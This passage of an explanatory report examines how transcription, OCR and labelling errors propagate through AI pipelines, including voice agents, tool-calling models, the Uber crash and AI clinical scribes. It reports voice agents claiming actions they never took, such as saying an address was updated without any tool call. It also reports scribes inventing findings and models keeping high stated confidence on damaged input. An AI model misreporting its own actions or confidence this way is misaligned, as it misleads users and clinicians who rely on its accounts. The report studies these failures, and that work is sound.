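A drug order doesn't need anything so elaborate, since the calculation that brought R to 84 percent used only two names and two scores. The team also acknowledges that internal states are hard for people to interpret and that the receiving model has to be compatible with them.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey the wider field and sort signals of uncertainty by where they get used:

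- **P1, inside one request to a model.** For example, a model stops writing early because its own token probabilities are low.
- **P2, between components of a system.** For example, software sends a question to a stronger model because the first one gave a low score.
- **P3, beyond the technical system.** For example, a user sees a warning and checks the answer, or an organisation restricts a product because audits keep finding doubtful output.

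In a spoken order, the 10 percent for R exists at P1, inside the recogniser. If the recogniser deletes it, it never reaches P2, and neither the pharmacist nor the hospital's safety committee can act on it. Xia and colleagues argue that governance at P3 cannot restore a signal that the system lost at P2. That is true, but people can sometimes get new evidence instead. The pharmacist who queried the procarbazine order had no score, but got new evidence by phoning the prescriber. A hospital that notices a pattern of errors can also make its supplier keep the alternatives, which helps with later orders but not with the one that went wrong.

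Passing on a number is not enough, since the next stage may misread it. Xia and colleagues name three ways for this to happen, and all of them could easily occur with spoken orders:

- **Semantic drift:** a number changes its meaning when software transforms it. If a recogniser gives nine everyday words 0.99 each and the drug name 0.55, the sentence averages 0.95, and the doubt about the name has practically vanished.
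- **Object drift:** a later stage takes uncertainty about one thing for uncertainty about another. A 0.95 chance that the doctor said "C" becomes a 0.95 chance that C is the right drug.
- **Role mismatch:** a score gets a job it isn't good enough for. A score that ranks candidates quite well may be a bad basis for deciding which orders go through without review.

The taxonomy describes systems but doesn't predict how much damage a given handoff will do. Xia and colleagues leave open the question of when a calibrated score stays calibrated after several stages have combined or reused it.

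### When a later model can repair the transcript

Language models are very good at making sense of garbled text, so a capable one may work out what the speaker meant. If it does, the discarded alternatives hardly matter.

Passing on only one answer works when other words in the speech carry the same information as the one that was transcribed wrongly. Billa connected one language model to a large version of Whisper and then to a small, less accurate one. Both pipelines were 85.0 percent accurate at sorting news items by topic. A news item usually contains plenty of clues to its topic, so losing one rarely changes the answer. On common-sense questions, the pipeline with the small version scored only 0.6 points lower.

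Some sentences contain only one clue to the right answer. One of the common-sense questions involved "a mountie at a subway", and the right answer was Toronto. The recogniser transcribed "a mountie" as "Amante", which removed the only hint of Canada, and the language model chose New York.

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) tested whether stronger language models repair more transcription errors. They had a synthetic voice read 1,500 Korean questions, added noise, transcribed the results with Whisper and gave the transcripts to four language models. Each model also received a correct written passage containing the answer, which gave it a fair amount of context for repairs. In mild noise, the models kept about 99 percent of the score they got with the exact questions. In the worst noise, where Whisper got about half the characters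 wrong, they kept about 67 percent.

The larger models answered more questions correctly, but noise reduced their scores by roughly the same proportion. In the worst noise, a model with 7 billion parameters kept 63 percent of its score, and two with 32 billion kept 67 and 68 percent. The fourth kept the most, 71 percent, but was the weakest on exact questions. All four are small by late-2026 standards, so a frontier model might well correct more errors, but some transcripts would still lack the necessary evidence.

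Jung and Choi also tried telling the models that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors. This made almost no difference to the two largest models and made the other two worse. Like the disclaimers in dictated hospital records, the warning didn't indicate which words might be wrong.

Repair is hardest when both drugs are plausible. "Start C, 10 mg once daily" still makes sense if C is replaced with R. To repair it, a model needs a reason to suspect the name and enough evidence to choose another. The garbled "flucocytosine" was easier for GPT-5 because the name itself was suspicious.

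Even with two real drugs, the context is sometimes strong enough. If a doctor renews a prescription and the patient has taken R for years but never C, the record may well favour R by more than the 930 to 1 that the table requires. A new prescription is harder because the record often fits several drugs, and the spoken name may be the only way to tell them apart.

A pipeline can also skip the transcript by using a direct-audio model, a language model that takes sound as input. The sound contains at least as much information as a transcript made from it, by the data-processing inequality, but a model may fail to use that information. In Jung and Choi's test, a direct-audio model beat a pipeline built on a similar language model at every noise level, and by more in the worst noise. Billa found the opposite with other models and tasks. In loud babble, the best Whisper pipeline lost at most 4.2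 points of accuracy, while direct-audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the tasks. Billa also found that some direct-audio models form the words of a transcript internally and need them to do their tasks. These models may therefore represent a single wrong word internally, much as a pipeline passes one on.

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples of both outcomes with noisy spoken commands. When the recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", the pipeline predicted the wrong object and action, whereas a direct-audio model could often recover the intention in such cases. However, when a request mentioned rap music, the direct-audio model got the type of request right but replaced "rap" with "rock". A drug name is the same kind of detail, because the model has to get the exact word.

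### Why multiplying accuracies misleads

People often estimate a pipeline's reliability by multiplying the accuracies of its stages. With five stages that are each right 95 percent of the time, this gives 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the results would be wrong. The calculation holds if each stage is right 95 percent of the time whenever all earlier stages were right. That is true if errors are independent, but they usually aren't, because a noisy recording or an unusual patient can cause errors at several stages.

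Suppose that 90 percent of recordings are clear and every stage handles them perfectly. The other 10 percent are noisy, and each stage has an even chance of getting them right. Each stage still has an accuracy of 95 percent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), but the chance that all five are right is now:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.90

Multiplying the stages' accuracies underestimates how often the pipeline as a whole is right, and greatly overestimates it for noisy recordings, only 3 percent of which get through all five stages without an error. Depending on how the errors overlap, five stages that are each 95 percent accurate can all be right from 75 to 95 percent of the time. None of these figures account for a later stage repairing an earlier mistake. If developers measured each stage's accuracy on correct input, the result also doesn't show how the stage handles a wrong transcript.

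Correlated errors make extra stages less effective as safety checks. If two checks each miss 5 percent of wrong-drug orders independently, both miss only 0.25 percent. If they miss the same orders, the combined miss rate stays at 5 percent, which is 20 times as high. Two models that read the same wrong transcript could easily miss nearly all the same orders.

Billa compared the errors of Ultravox, a direct-audio model, with those of a pipeline built on the same language model. When both put a news item in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In 81 percent of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the language model probably caused them. A second answer from a system built on the same model is therefore a much weaker check than it seems.

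### How changing labels hid a pedestrian's path

Similar losses can happen when the input is visual. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

The car used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One part of the software detected objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The next part used the object's earlier positions and the typical goal of objects with that label to predict where it would go. But whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions.

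| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
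| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. Her successive positions showed her moving across the road, whatever the software labelled her, but each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The repeated changes were also a sign that the current label was unreliable, but the software didn't factor that into its prediction. When it recognised the danger, avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than its design allowed. It held off braking for a second, as designed, to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

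The lost positions were only one reason for the wrong predictions. According to the NTSB, the software also never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The investigators named as the probable cause of the crash not the software but the failure of the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, to watch the road. They listed Uber's poor safety culture and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

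Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The new software also identified the woman as a pedestrian and allowed for crossings away from a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

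## Which recognition errors change what an agent does

Most wrong words in a transcript do no harm. If someone says "Set the temperature to 22" and the recogniser writes "Set a temperature to 22", a language model will almost certainly still issue the right tool call. If the recogniser writes "Set the temperature to 32", the room ends up ten degrees too warm. Both transcripts have one wrong word in five, a WER of 20 percent.

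Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, use this example to introduce a test of which errors change an agent's actions, where an agent is a language model that acts through tool calls. They took 594 spoken English requests from two public benchmarks. The right response was a particular tool call for 540 of them and no call for the other 54. Three recognisers transcribed the recordings, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, acted on the transcripts. An action counted as correct only if both the tool and its arguments were right.

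| Transcript | WER | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| True transcript | – | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

The agent got more than one request in six wrong even when it received the speaker's exact words. With Whisper's transcripts, its failures rose from 105 to 149.

In this table, each extra point of WER goes with a loss of about 1.2 points in correct actions, and ranking the recognisers by WER puts them in the right order. Three recognisers are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer could reasonably use WER to choose among them. WER is much less useful for predicting which requests will go wrong.

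### Changing one word at a time

Recognisers often make several errors in one sentence, so it is hard to tell which one caused a wrong action. Wang and colleagues therefore also took the true transcripts of 210 requests and made seven versions of each, with a single edit to a different kind of word in each version. The net loss for each kind of word is the number of actions that went from right to wrong, minus the number that went from wrong to right, as a share of the 210 requests. Editing numbers produced a net loss of (51 − 5) / 210, or 21.9 percentage points.

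| Edited word | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss, Qwen (points) | Net loss, Llama (points) | Real errors followed by a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 | 20 of 42 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 35 of 104 |
| Name of a person, place, product, etc. | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 37 of 128 |
| Word that determines which action to take | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 23 of 87 |
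| Other detail needed for the call | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 29 of 159 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 19 of 201 |
| Other word the task doesn't need | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 17 of 236 |

A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. The last column covers real errors by the three recognisers. Many of those transcripts contained several errors, so a wrong action after a misheard "the" may be due to another error in the same transcript. Even so, the kinds of word rank in the same order of risk as in the edited transcripts.

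Errors in negations were the most dangerous but also the rarest. Errors in numbers and names preceded more wrong actions in total, because the recognisers made more of them. A developer with limited time might therefore start with numbers and names, unless the agent performs tasks where a lost "not" would be disastrous.

Only 51 of the 210 edits to numbers turned a right action into a wrong one. This is surprisingly low, because an agent that copies an altered number into its tool call should fail almost every time. Wang and colleagues do not explain the result. Perhaps some edits were easy to repair, such as "for" in place of "four", or some requests contained the same detail twice. In either case, the average understates the danger of an error like "32" in place of "22".

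The team also tested how well facts about the edit predict a failure, using the same kind of score as before, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Simple facts such as the share of words changed gave 0.62. Adding two measures of how much the meaning changed raised the score to 0.70, adding whether the word mattered to the task raised it to 0.73, and adding the kind of word raised it to 0.78. The prediction requires the true transcript, so it can help developers test a system but can't warn anyone during a call.

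### Valid commands with wrong values

Across all seven kinds of edit, 216 actions went from right to wrong:

| What was wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The value of an argument | 103 | 47.7% |
| Missing or invalid arguments | 48 | 22.2% |
| The choice of tool | 42 | 19.4% |
| The decision whether to call a tool | 17 | 7.9% |
| Malformed output | 6 | 2.8% |

Many systems check a command's format before running it, confirming that it has the required fields and that each holds the right type of value. Such a check would stop the 6 malformed commands and perhaps some of the 48 with missing or invalid arguments. It would miss at least the remaining 162, or 75 percent. The procarbazine order would have passed too. A check on the values could reject a room temperature of 220 degrees but probably not one of 32.

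These shares depend on the design of the test, which used equal numbers of edits to each kind of word, while real recognisers produce a different mix. But *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger commercial models that take sound directly. It turned 313 written requests into synthetic speech and looked at the cases that a model got right from text but wrong from speech. Wrong argument values made up 57.2 percent of these failures for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 54.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, while missing or invalid arguments made up only 5.2 and 2.8 percent. Wrong decisions about whether to use a tool were much more common than in the other test, at 25.8 and 37.4 percent, so speech seems to affect that decision as well as the details that these models fill in.

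The test by Wang and colleagues has other limits. It covers only English requests that need at most one tool call, the speech is largely synthetic, and the two language models have 7 and 8 billion parameters. A frontier model would probably repair more of the errors, but would be unlikely to repair one like "32" for "22". The researchers also didn't match their edits by how easily a recogniser would confuse the words. They didn't weigh the consequences of errors either, so setting the heating to 23 instead of 22 counts the same as setting it to 32.

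### When many wrong words do little harm

A high WER can also exaggerate the damage. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, collected from YouTube videos. The recogniser had a WER of 30.25 percent, or about two wrong words in a typical seven-word question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question twice, once from the true transcript and once from the recogniser's, and also graded the answers from 1 to 5.

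With the recogniser's transcripts, 11.9 percent of the answers got a worse grade, 4.8 percent got a better one and 83.3 percent stayed the same. The net loss of 7.1 points is close to the 7.4 points that the tool-calling agent lost with Whisper, at nearly five times the WER. The comparison is rough, because quiz grades and exact matches for tool calls are different measures, but it shows that a WER means little unless you know the task.

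One reason may be that many of the wrong words were only slightly wrong, since the recogniser got about 10 percent of the characters wrong. A second recogniser's WER was only 5 points higher, at 35.23 percent, but it got 22 percent of the characters wrong. The average grade fell from 3.63 to 3.40 with the first recogniser and to 3.09 with the second, more than twice the loss.

The 4.8 percent of answers that improved probably did so more by chance than because of the errors, since a recognition error rarely adds useful information. Chance presumably also explains some of the 11.9 percent that got worse. The grading adds some uncertainty too, because Gemini was somewhat stricter than human raters on good answers and more lenient on bad ones.

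One question was about the cause of ringworm. The recogniser changed "tāmara vēṭi" to "sāmar vēṭa", which turned the question into something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?" Gemini correctly answered "fungus" from the true transcript but "heat" from the wrong one. The new question makes no sense, and a person would probably have asked the speaker to repeat it. Anyone who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect the transcript. Jung and Choi found a similar problem in Korean, where a single wrong character could change a question's meaning.

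### Voice agents in longer conversations

An agent in a conversation has more words to mishear, but it can also ask about them. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial voice agents, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, on 278 customer service tasks, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. Simulated customers phoned the agents, which all processed audio directly. The agents completed 31 to 51 percent of the tasks when speech was clear, and 26 to 38 percent with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the same tasks in text.

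Mishearing explains only part of this gap. GPT-5 could reason at length before replying, whereas GPT-4.1, which does not, completed only 54 percent of tasks in text. With clear speech, the best voice agent came within 3 points of that. Two raters also identified the first critical error in each of 91 failed conversations. The agent had misheard something in 26 of them and made a logical mistake in 29. Others began with an invented fact or action, such as telling a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making a tool call.

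The agents' recognition errors often involved a name or an email address that they needed to verify the customer's identity. They got these wrong even when customers spelled them out, and could then do nothing else for them. This is frustrating but fairly safe, because the database rejects a wrong name and everyone notices. By contrast, *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) gives the example of an agent that hears "fifteen Oak Street" as "fifty" and sends a package to the wrong address. If there is a house at number fifty, the system will not detect the error. The paper also describes agents that act before a customer has finished correcting a request. The agent may understand the correction correctly, but the order has already gone out with the old address.

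The damage from a misheard detail depends partly on the software that receives the command. Errors in passwords and account numbers are fairly safe, since most wrong ones match nothing. Errors in street numbers, dates and doses are riskier because nearby values are usually valid too. According to a summary of *BFCL Audio*, a benchmark of about 6,200 spoken tasks, the worst mistakes are "quiet ones", such as misheard names and numbers. Noise reduced even the best system's performance on the benchmark by about 10 percent.

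*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents, seven of which were pipelines with a separate recogniser, on 213 tasks for airlines, human resources and IT support. One wrong character in a confirmation code can make the code useless while barely affecting the WER of the conversation, so the study measured the share of key details, such as codes, names and dates, that each recogniser got right. Across the seven pipelines, this share had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. Pipelines that got fewer than 70 percent of the key details right completed 37 percent of tasks on average, compared with 60 percent for the others.

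This correlation is based on only seven systems, which also differed in their language models, so some of it may come from good recognisers being paired with good language models. The tests with worse audio are better evidence that recognition itself matters, because they compared each system with itself. A French accent and coffee-shop noise each cut the pipelines' task completion by 10 points on average, and the two together cut it by 19. The three agents that take in and produce sound directly lost no more than 5 points on average with the accent and noise combined.

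Some pipelines in *EVA-Bench* used quite capable language models. One with GPT-5.4 completed 61 percent of the tasks, and one with Gemini 3 Flash completed 74 percent. Neither this benchmark nor *τ-Voice* covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and a November 2026 survey, *Voice Agents* (2026), still relies on the *τ-Voice* figures from March. Newer models would probably make fewer logic mistakes, so misheard details would account for a larger share of the failures.

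### Misread documents

Scores for optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads scanned pages, have the same problem. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems on 859 pages of financial documents in which experts had marked 9,481 important facts. It compared the proportion of those facts that the output preserved with a standard score for how many words the output shares with the original.

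| System | Word overlap | Facts right | Currency signs and units right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| MinerU2.5 | 95.7% | 94.6% | 54.1% |

PP-OCRv5 reproduced the text more closely but got more of the facts wrong. MinerU2.5 got nearly 99 percent of the numbers right, yet it lost or changed almost half of the currency signs and scale words like "million". These units made up only 9 percent of the marked facts, so the errors have little effect on its overall score for facts. Accountants also put negative numbers in brackets, so an OCR system that reads "(1,200)" as "1,200" turns a loss into a profit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the same objection to character error rates, which treat "12,500.00" for "1,250.00" much like a typo in prose.

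Neither of these papers tests how the errors affect a later action, but *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how they affect answers. In its test, a system searched scanned documents and answered questions about them. With perfect text, the system got every answer right. For one type of document, the OCR software was 82.9 percent accurate, but only 53.0 percent of the answers were right. For other types, the language model made up for poor OCR and answered well, as Gemini did with most of the Telugu questions.

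### Do models show any doubt?

Calling a model confident can mean that it gives its answer a high probability or that it acts when it could have requested clarification. These need separate evidence, because a model might give its answer a probability of 60 percent and still place an order based on it.

Recognisers' confidence scores become less reliable in heavy noise, when they are needed most. According to *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025), Whisper's confidence is reasonably well calibrated for clear speech and moderate noise, but as the noise increases, Whisper more often assigns high confidence to wrong words.

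What happens to a language model's stated confidence when a transcript is wrong? There seems to be no published study that measures this directly. The nearest evidence comes from models that receive several kinds of input, such as text, sound and video, some of which the researchers have damaged:

- *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to about 61 percent when two of the inputs were damaged, while the average confidence of every model stayed at 78 percent or more. When the models reasoned step by step, six of the eight had a confidence near 100 percent however bad the inputs were.
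- *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports that four models labelled 17 percent of their wrong answers "high confidence" with clean inputs and 32 percent with damaged ones.

In both cases, confidence did not fall enough to reflect the damage to the input. Misheard speech could well be harder for a model to detect than a blurred video, because a wrong transcript can be a grammatical, ordinary sentence.

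Even a drop in stated confidence might not help much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that four models' stated confidence barely separated their right answers from their wrong ones, with scores of 0.53 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. Estimates from the models' internal probabilities did better, at 0.63 to 0.75. Both measures helped predict when a model would decline to answer. The tests used ordinary questions without transcription errors.

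In the test by Wang and colleagues, the agent still issued a readable tool call in at least 193 of the 216 cases where an edit spoiled the action. The scoring gave no credit for asking a question, so this is not quite a fair test of caution. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, which announced the benchmark of that name in 2025, describes a fairer test. Its instructions warned the models not to trust the transcript blindly, and they could ask about spellings without losing points. Pipelines still did 10 to 20 percent worse than with written requests, largely because they mishandled dictated names and similar details. In one example, the user wanted to move the file "final_report.pdf", but the transcript had "final report.pdf", and the model tried to move a file of that name without asking. The attempt produced an error message, which at least revealed the mistake.

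Models differ greatly in how often they ask for clarification when they should. *MIST* (2026) covers spoken requests in smart homes, including some too vague to carry out without a further question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 93.3 percent of the vague requests, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 10.6 percent. This suggests that better models may largely solve the problem of vague requests. But a misheard request, unlike a vague one, often has no obvious missing information. A mishearing could also easily produce a request that names a device the home doesn't have. All the Gemini 2.5 models responded wrongly to such requests more than 70 percent of the time, often by trying to carry them out anyway.

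## Wrong drugs and reversed findings in AI-written clinical notes

The voice agents in these tests acted without anyone checking what they had heard. An ambient scribe is supposed to be safer, because a clinician reads its draft before the note enters the patient's record. About 40 percent of UK GPs say they have used a scribe, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences*.

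A typical scribe turns a visit into a note in five steps:

1. A microphone records the conversation.
2. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript.
3. A language model picks out what seems medically relevant and writes a structured note, with the patient's history, the findings, the diagnosis and the plan.
4. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and signs it.
5. The signed note goes into the record, and sometimes into a letter to the patient.

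During the visit, the doctor can repeat or spell out a drug name, but has to guess which names need it. The main check comes at step 4. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes staff responsible for checking notes and letters before adding anything to the record. After that, a colleague or the patient may still notice a mistake.

Nobody normally corrects the transcript before the language model uses it. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that a draft appears about a minute after a 15-minute visit. Doctors who dictate see their own sentences on the screen and may notice a strange one. An AI scribe rewrites the conversation, so a misheard word can end up in a polished sentence that nobody said. Other software may then rely on that sentence. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) points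 out that scribes shape what later systems, including other AI tools, receive and act on.

### The same consultation with and without noise

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how much background noise harms such a pipeline. They used about 52 hours of recordings from 272 simulated consultations in English. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each recording, and Qwen3-235B, a large open language model, turned the transcript into a structured note. The team then mixed noise into the same recordings and ran them again. They used the same instructions and settings for the language model, with no randomness in its output, so changes in the notes came from changes in the transcripts.

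A third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, graded every note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. A grade of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning the note had at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk. Without added noise, 13.6 percent of the notes were unsafe. The table shows the share with noise. At 15 decibels (dB), the conversation has about 30 times the power of the added sound, and at 5 dB about three times.

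| Added sound | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, cafeteria or traffic noise | 27.2% | 25.7% | 40.4% |
| Other people talking | 66.9% | 78.7% | 91.5% |

The mildest background noise raised the word error rate only from 16.54 to 17.25 percent, but it doubled the number of unsafe notes from 37 to 74. The conversations averaged about eleven and a half minutes, or roughly 1,700 words at 150 words a minute. An increase of 0.71 points therefore means about 12 more errors per conversation, and one error can be enough to make a note unsafe.

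Some of the errors were very small. One patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the noisy transcript left out "don't", so the note recorded a symptom the patient had denied. Another patient's pain had been intense for "the last two hours", which became "the last two days" and could make an emergency look less urgent. A third patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, but the transcript had three or four steps. The transcript of a consultation about an aching ankle included an added sentence, "I take Metformin", which would suggest to any later reader that the patient has diabetes.

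The language model also rated the urgency of each patient's case. With mild background noise, the rating stayed the same in 93 percent of consultations, so a developer who monitored only these ratings would have noticed little.

Background voices did far more harm than noise, even when they were much quieter than the conversation. The recogniser transcribes speech, and nothing in this setup restricted it to the people in the conversation. As the voices got louder, the words it inserted rose from 3 to almost 15 per 100 spoken. At the loudest level, the word error rate reached 54.7 percent, and probably few notes were still accurate.

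GPT-5.2 graded the notes against a list of facts that it had drafted and physicians had corrected, but Jiang and colleagues don't report comparing its grades with those of doctors. Since it graded clean and noisy notes in the same way, the doubling is more trustworthy than the 13.6 percent. The small dip at 10 dB is probably chance. The team tested only one recogniser and one language model, and a product with better microphones or software that separates speakers might do much better. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* describes a simulation with junior doctors in which one participant was surprised that a loud bleep and background noise had added nothing to the note.

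### Errors in commercial scribes

In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province had chosen scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, had given every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals had assessed the resulting notes. All 20 of the products that it approved had made mistakes:

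- 12 named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that the doctor had found "no masses".
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Note accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the competition, or about 4 percent, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30 percent. A product could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

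The 12 out of 20 figure can't be treated as an error rate because the test used only two recordings. Most of the 12 products may have got the same drug name wrong, and some may use the same recogniser. The audit doesn't name the drugs or show which stage failed, so the recogniser may have transcribed the name incorrectly or the language model may have changed it. The products could also perform worse in practice than in the test, because bidders processed the recordings on their own premises and could have submitted the best of several attempts.

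Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports two main replies from critics of the audit. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, said the tests dated from 2024 and better systems had appeared since. He also said every serious deployment assumes that clinicians review the notes. Ontario's doctors did have guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the software wasn't required to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight in future competitions, but agreed to set minimum scores and to look into mandatory confirmation.

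Newer systems are probably better, but they still make errors with drugs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations and collected most of the notes in August 2026. AI models searched the 565 notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3 percent of the notes. Many of these errors concerned allergies and medication. Two doctors checked samples of the surviving errors and agreed with the models on 32 out of 33.

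Not all of these errors began with a misheard word. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible. The recogniser may well have transcribed that call perfectly, but the note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

The 31.3 percent figure depends on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced a reviewing model's strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes had an error. A hospital therefore can't compare two products by their published error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same standard to both.

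Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, did compare two products on the same material. Medical residents and researchers acted out scripts based on 11 real visits, which gave 22 draft notes per product. The residents then looked for errors:

| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong information | 4 | 6 |
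| Addition | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

Products A and B made almost the same number of errors, but A left out more information and B included more that was unnecessary. Only 10 of the 127 errors were wrong information, the category that would include a substituted drug. A scribe could make few errors overall and still be dangerous for prescriptions.

Human notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found invented content in 31 percent of its AI notes and in 20 percent of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. The vendor has an interest in the result, and its standard may be strict, since a fifth of the doctors' own notes failed it. Still, a hospital needs to know how many errors a scribe adds to those its doctors would make anyway.

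A misheard drug name is sometimes easy to spot because the result makes no sense in a clinical note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch-speaking clinic describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. It also turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported "geen lol", or no fun. In both cases the software replaced a rare name with everyday words, as one would expect from a recogniser that favours common text.

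### When an interpreter makes the first mistake

The first stage of a pipeline can also be a person, such as an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. The interpreter made 20 scripted errors, a mix of omissions, changes and additions. Two commercial scribes carried 11 and 12 of these errors into their notes.

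The scribes had an advantage over an English-speaking doctor because the recording contained the patient's own words as well as the interpreter's version. Yet of the 10 errors in interpreting what the patient said, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. When a patient's throat itched and the interpreter said it was burning, both scribes wrote that it was burning. The original speech was usable at least some of the time, though. When the interpreter left out that a child wheezed, the scribe with explicit support for Spanish still included the wheezing in its note.

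Errors in the other direction, from the clinician to the patient, reached the notes much less often (3 and 2 out of 10). In one scenario, the clinician told the patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours, as the clinician had said, so nothing in the record would show that the patient had gone home with the wrong instruction. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as a success for the scribes, which is reasonable for a study of notes but not for judging whether the patient is safe.

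In another case, the clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no. Both notes recorded no black stools, although the patient had never heard that question. Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding, so a doctor who later reads either note might wrongly rule out bleeding.

This could be called either an interpreter's error or an invention by the scribe. Without such borderline cases, the totals fall from 11 and 12 to 9 and 11. The study tested two products on 20 scripted errors in August 2025, which isn't enough to give a reliable rate for real clinics. It also covered only finished notes, so it can't show whether the recogniser failed to transcribe the Spanish or the language model didn't use it.

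### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Clinicians make many corrections to AI-drafted notes, but these reveal only the errors that someone noticed. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which covered AI drafts from 200 visits, the most frequent edits concerned lab tests and other orders (40.0 percent), symptoms (30.3 percent) and prescriptions (27.3 percent). The 30 clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* gave reasons that included transcription errors, statements attributed to the wrong speaker and overconfident claims without evidence.

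The best evidence on how doctors use these drafts in practice comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In the pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found a potentially serious error in 19 of those, or 5.3 percent, including a wrong dose in the treatment plan and an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor had never given. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had such an error.

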